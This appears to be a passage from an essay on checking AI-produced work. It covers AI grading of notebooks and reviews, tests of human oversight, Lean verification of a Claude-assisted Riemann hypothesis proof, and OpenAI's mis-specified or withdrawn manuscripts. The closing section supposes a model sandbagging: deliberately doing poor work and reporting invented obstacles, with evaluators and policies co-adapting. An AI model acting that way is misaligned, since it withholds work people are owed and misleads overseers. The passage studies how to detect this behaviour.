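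*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) offers a compromise for small studies. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra grade participants' data-analysis notebooks on eight criteria. For each mark, the model gave a short justification and cited the supporting notebook cells by number. Two researchers then checked all 160 marks, 80 each, and corrected the mistakes. The cell numbers make a mark easier to check, but they do not help a reader find relevant evidence the model overlooked. Checking every mark would also be impossible during RL, where a single run can involve millions of answers.

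How well human oversight of AI appears to work depends on what researchers measure. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists judge whether each criticism in reviews of papers from Nature journals was correct, important and supported by evidence. It assessed criticisms individually because two reviews can give similar overall scores for different reasons. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a test of AI-assisted social science, counts it as a success when the lead researcher notices a flaw and stops a project before publication. This is sensible, but a researcher who stopped every project would also never publish a flawed one. A fair test of human oversight therefore has to count the good work that people reject as well as the bad work they catch.

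### What a computer check leaves to experts

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid reading an argument that is too long for any of them to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 24 years to read at ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

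A formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The computer confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, and it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four things that they established:

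- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
- The code proves that exact statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
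- The proof is valid. Several independent programs checked it, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Only the statement required expert judgement about mathematical meaning, and it is far shorter than the proof. The other checks mostly required computing power and careful engineering. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

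The formal statement of a theorem matters because a proof checker such as Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers but writes "for every number, there is a larger number". Lean would accept a proof of this trivial fact, and only a reader who understood the intended theorem would notice that the word "prime" was missing.

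Lean code published with a paper does not always cover the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with Lean code. According to a passage of that post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for around 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume that a computer had checked the whole result.

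Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A formal check of the faulty argument would have caught the wrong sign, whereas a person or a model reading hundreds of manuscripts can easily miss one. The three withdrawals do not establish an error rate for the papers without code, because mathematicians could not have read them all in a day.

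A formal check also establishes only that a theorem is true, so people still have to work out why. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their announcement by saying they looked forward to work explaining the proof's new ideas. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of several AI models. The draft reduced the Riemann hypothesis to 13 assumptions that it did not prove outright, and it took some of what it needed from the Lean code.

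Mathematicians also have to decide what is worth formalising and how to organise it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large coordinated effort, but warns that rushing to formalise everything would waste resources and could do lasting damage.

A valid proof of a correct formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis would settle the mathematical question. Most professional work has no equivalent to that formal statement, and an answer can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be poor. Experts therefore have to keep checking whether the rubric and the grader identify good answers.

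### If a model did poor work on purpose

The errors discussed so far come from a lack of ability or from pursuing a faulty reward. A model might also be able to do a task well and choose not to. A grader that sees only the finished work could mistake this for a lack of ability, because an obstacle the model invented can look much like a real one in its report.

A developer could look for such behaviour by giving the model the same task under different descriptions. If the model did much better under one description than another, the task's difficulty could not explain the worse result.

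Yang and colleagues warn that policies and their evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. They list independent audits as one way people can still express what they want from a model. For open-ended research, an auditor might have to repeat part of the work to find out whether the model could have done better.
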